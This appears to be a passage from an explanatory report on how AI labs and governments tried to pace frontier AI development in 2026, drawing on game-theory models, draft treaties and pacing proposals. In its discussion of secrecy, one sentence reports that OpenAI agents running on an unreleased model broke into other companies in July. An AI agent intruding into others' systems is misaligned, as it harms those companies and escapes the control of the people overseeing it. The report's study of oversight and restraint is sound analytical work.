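*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes other changes at Anthropic. The company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. It had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and it had limited its own use of one model pending more tests. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

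Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in early December. But Anthropic would lose the full six weeks only if its research stopped completely, which it did not.

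### OpenAI's limits on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI developers must keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and wanted every frontier lab to promise the same.

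OpenAI proposed to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the right word a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. In general, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

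where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word that actually appeared and *N* is the number of words. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

Perplexity is a single number, which makes it easy to compare, and Pachocki had already published OpenAI's own scores. But the score depends on the text used to measure it, which all labs would have to agree on and keep out of their training data. It could also fail to reflect much of what makes recent models powerful. The kind of training that made DeepSeek's R1 good at mathematics, for example, does not aim to improve the prediction of ordinary text, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable model.

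Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It cited its own September pause, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost", to argue that cautious labs need shared rules so that they are not left behind.

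### What slowed and what did not

The steps that delayed something in 2026 were these:

| When | Who acted | What they held back |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 1 | Commerce Department | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June and July | US officials | The full rollout of GPT-5.6 |
| July | OpenAI | Part of its training |
| From September 25 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models |
| November to January or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model |

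None of the 2026 attempts to slow development resulted from an agreement between competitors. This counts against the simplest account of the race, in which no lab can ever stop alone. It fits a weaker account, in which labs can pause briefly while continuing as much of their research as possible.

Customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, by Rojas's account. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it paused training. But a slowdown in development affects release dates only later, because a lab trains a model well before it sells it. Any visible effect of Anthropic's delay will come in 2027.

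Measures of capability do not show a slowdown either. METR's time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, stopping all progress for six weeks would leave models able to handle tasks about 23 percent shorter than they otherwise could on any later date. Anthropic's delay stopped only one part of its work, and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

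The acceleration of the past year outweighs delays of this size. METR estimated a rate of progress 1.9 times the earlier one. At that rate, Anthropic could stop work for six weeks in every half-year and still make as much progress in that half-year as it used to make in almost nine months.

### Who gains from a slowdown

The companies calling for a slowdown are mostly the leading ones, and critics suspect them of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it from competition. Amodei acknowledges the accusation, but he also gave his critics some evidence when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." A company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei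 also backs three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a pace he helps set.

A slowdown would favor the leader under some rules but not others. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. If a law halved the speed of both, the follower would need twelve months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead measured in time would double. If the law instead set a threshold that neither could cross without proving its safeguards, the leader might have to wait while the follower caught up. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower that adopted the same rule would seldom have to wait. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against a uniform speed limit combined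 with chip controls than against thresholds and waiting periods.

Amodei's position on other laws is also evidence that he isn't seeking protection from regulation. Companies that want such protection usually ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields anyone who complies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei opposing both provisions. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every regulation.

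More than half of the July statement's signers worked for companies other than Anthropic, the leading developer. Many of them were at labs that would have to stop trying to overtake Anthropic if everyone slowed down at the same rate.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic's restraint has hurt it. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. If investors reward caution, Amodei will find it harder to present the delay as a sacrifice, but other labs will have less to fear from copying it.

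## What restraint between rivals would require

Every company that paused in 2026 could start again whenever it liked. Restraint will last only if each party keeps preferring it, even when breaking away could bring large gains. Several recent models describe the conditions under which self-interested rivals would keep restraining themselves without anyone forcing them.

### When two firms would hold back

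*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up, because the risky model still exists.

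In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far the firms have gone beyond that point. Let *λ* be this danger per year and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Racing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of *α* a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of *β*. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β*, but they risk losing everything. If both slow to the speed of safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but safely. They do better by pacing together than by racing together if

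*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

A leader whose rival will race regardless has less reason to slow down. It avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead, but its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It will slow down anyway only if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

When the danger lies between these two values, the firms are in an assurance game. Below the lower value, both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not even in a prisoner's dilemma. They wouldn't want an agreement even if it were easy to enforce, though the public would still be at risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to the firms only through lost profits, and they point out that pacing is easier to sustain if firms also care about the harm to others.

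For illustration, suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, that safety research moves at half of full speed, and that firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year. The model then gives these results:

| Danger per year | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest pause that both firms would accept | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that pacing can survive |
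|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Racing | None | None |
| 11% | Racing or pacing | 4 months | 8 months |
| 15% | Racing or pacing | 15 months | 4 years |
| 30% | Pacing | 34 months | No limit |

Firms that have already moved ahead of safety research have to pause until it catches up. They lose growth while they wait and still face the danger, so they keep racing if the wait would be too long. Even at a danger of 30 percent a year, these firms would not wait three years, so governments would have to impose any agreement to stop for decades. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it moved at three-quarters of full speed, the two critical levels of danger would fall from 10 and 20 percent a year to 5 and 10 percent.

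Restraint also means the leader loses its lead. In the pacing outcome that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader eventually slows down, while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would preserve both commercial advantage and the American lead, but their model contains no such arrangement. Still, a leader may lose little by trying. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down and finds its rival still racing ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, though the danger in that example is close to the level at which the leader would slow down anyway.

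Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm can see the other's models only on release, one can speed up in private and build a lead before the other reacts. With any such delay, racing remains a stable outcome no matter how great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for evaluators who work inside labs and can report progress before release. Their analysis may understate the problem, because it assumes that an unreleased model can't hurt anyone. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July were running on an unreleased model.

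### When winning is not worth the risk

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state races because it expects superintelligence to give it overwhelming power. But if the technology is that powerful, a rival that is about to lose has a reason to attack first. The winner may also be unable to control what it has built, and if it can, the few people in charge may no longer have to answer to voters.

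The argument depends on a state gaining more from joint restraint than from winning alone. Katzke and Futerman value joint restraint at 10 and winning alone at 2. Someone can accept that AI will be very powerful and still reject those numbers. Amodei, for example, believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small." If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a trailing state has less reason to attack, but the winner also gains less.

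Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two states to stop out of self-interest. They give a safe win a value of 1 and a catastrophe a cost of *C*, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Suppose the states are evenly matched. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent, but its AI then has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas give the value that *C* must reach before a state will pause:

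| | If its rival also pauses | Even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A government that equates losing control with human extinction should have a *C* well above 1.6. But a government that thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe has a *C* of 0 in the winner-takes-all case, and it will race. Bessent's remarks about China are close to that view.

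The trailing state is harder to persuade. If the leader would win 73 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, the leader will join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.4, but the trailing state will not join until *C* reaches 2.8.

These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe, so pausing is closer to very careful development than to a ban. If some danger remained after the pause, or if nobody could ever collect the prize, a state would have less reason to stop. The model also treats each state as a single player that chooses once, although an American president could reverse a predecessor's decision.

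Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognize the danger, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Paying a laggard to wait

A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for holding back. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have modeled a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

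The size of the gap matters because shared knowledge makes the laggard a stronger competitor if it later breaks its promise. A leader that is two years ahead can share six months' worth of progress and still be 18 months ahead of a laggard that cheats, but one that is only three months ahead would lose its whole lead by sharing three months' worth. If the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, it has little to offer in return.

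By public measures, the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best American ones, so the United States has little room to offer China frontier methods in exchange for restraint. It could instead offer safety techniques or access to finished models, which would help China much less if it broke the agreement.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed design for a long halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two governments would form an executive council, which could admit others later, and would try to bring nearly every country into the coalition. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change the rules quickly.

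The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Such a limit could be enforced through chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones that few companies can make. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips.

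Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could match R1 after about 15 months. A single discovery can do more, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone equalled about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence agencies to check for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

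That part of the plan would work less well now, because AI systems do a growing share of the research and inspectors can't interview them the way they would interview people. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that labs are near this point or have already passed it.

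The halt could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success in aligning AI with human interests. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead, delay useful technology, hurt financial markets and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could abuse the powers it would give them, but think superintelligence controlled by one company would be a greater threat to democracy. They concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

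### Three ways to set a pace

Governments could start with a less drastic measure, pacing AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that pacing is easy to support but hard to carry out because nobody knows what it means in practice. He distinguishes input limits, which reduce the resources that go into improving AI; safety gates, which a developer must pass before going further; and speed limits, which cap progress over a given period. He would use all three in sequence.

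Input limits are the easiest to measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring each lab to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of its computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Labs would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from passing off capability research as safety work. A lab would then gain little from cheating because its rivals could read what it had found.

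*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting capability research to 15 percent of each lab's computing power, with independent auditors checking the lab's account of how it uses that power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this limit in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. Leicht thinks labs could game input limits fairly easily. Computing power is also only one input, and better algorithms would let a lab do more with its 15 percent.

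Safety gates target the danger more directly, but they depend on someone's judgment of how dangerous a model is. Lifland and colleagues consider a cap on risk the ideal rule if regulators could carry it out well, for example one that allows each company to create an existential risk of less than 1 percent a month. That cap would still allow each company a risk of about 11 percent over a year, and nobody can yet measure such risks nearly that precisely. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence are also safety gates.

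Amodei wants a waiting period before labs use a new model for AI research, which would limit the speed of AI development. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In August, he and his colleagues had suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. A waiting period is easier to check than a level of risk, though an auditor would still have to determine which models a lab's researchers were using and for what.

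### Inspectors, antitrust and breaches

Checking compliance with any of these rules requires someone inside the labs. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Competitors will accept these evaluators only if the evaluators can confirm that a lab is keeping to a limit without revealing how its models work. Anthropic's heavy redactions of METR's report suggest that this will be hard. An evaluator that the lab pays, or that depends on the lab for access, also has a reason to be lenient.

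Companies that tried to agree on a pace among themselves could break American antitrust law, and a concern for safety may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court replied that this amounted to rejecting the law itself.

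Antitrust law need not prevent such restraint. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can approve a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defense against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020. Congress could also impose the same limit on every lab, which would make an agreement unnecessary. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." That suspicion is reasonable, since companies that may discuss when to release their models could also use those discussions to keep out competitors or protect their prices. Limiting the exemption to specific safety measures and having officials present at the discussions would reduce that risk.

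An agreement also needs a response to cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pacing themselves by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. The threat is credible when the danger is moderate, because a firm then does better to race if its rival is racing. But real monitoring systems make mistakes, and a single false alarm would end such an agreement for good. Scher and colleagues prefer to begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and to disrupt a project directly only if those fail. Since the violator could be a nuclear power, the agreement would have to detect violations early enough for the milder steps to work.

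### Whether America can slow down without China

Few people in this debate think the United States should ignore China, but they disagree about how much it can do without a deal.

Amodei wants democratic countries to slow down only as much as their lead allows, without pausing, while they keep export controls on chips and coordinate with China as far as possible. Mowshowitz responds to worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

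The AI Futures Project thinks the lead is far too short. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. His group proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Chinese government still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

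Bessent and Trump say that slowing down would give China the advantage, and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leicht doubts that this argument will keep American politicians from restricting AI for much longer. He thinks the American lead is large enough, and the situation alarming enough, that Congress or the president may soon act with or without a deal. If nobody has prepared a better method by then, he expects something crude, such as closing a lab or two.

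Part of their disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects to need many years, and Scher and colleagues are prepared for it to take decades. Nobody can settle this in advance, because it depends on how hard it is to align systems that don't exist yet.

They also disagree about how long the American lead would allow the United States to delay, which depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. If a fraction *f* of China's progress depends on American progress in this way, a lead of *L* months lets the United States fall *L*/(1 − *f*) months behind its own schedule before China catches up. This total delay is the same whether the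 United States slows down slightly for a long time or stops completely for a short one.

| | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1/2 | *f* = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month lead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6-month lead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Amodei's year or two therefore fits within the lead only if China depends heavily on American work or tighter chip controls slow it down. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain only about six months by pausing on its own. The many years that Lifland wants are not possible under any of these assumptions. Even if Bessent is right that China would not choose to slow down, he could be wrong about how fast it could go. Nobody has measured *f*, and it could fall as Chinese labs train more of their own researchers and make more of their own chips.

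Whether China would accept a deal is also unknown. The AI Futures Project's plan would test this with an American pause for negotiations. By the same arithmetic, if half of China's progress depends on American work, a three-month pause would shorten the lead by a month and a half. For someone who thinks the lead is six months and the danger is high, that is a small loss in exchange for learning whether China would agree. An official who thinks the lead is three months and that second place would be a disaster would be giving up half the lead to a government that may only be stalling.

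Export controls make the choice harder because they lengthen the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety but also add to Chinese suspicions that the United States wants to contain China. The United States could offer to relax the controls as part of a deal, but it would lose some of its protection if the deal later collapsed.
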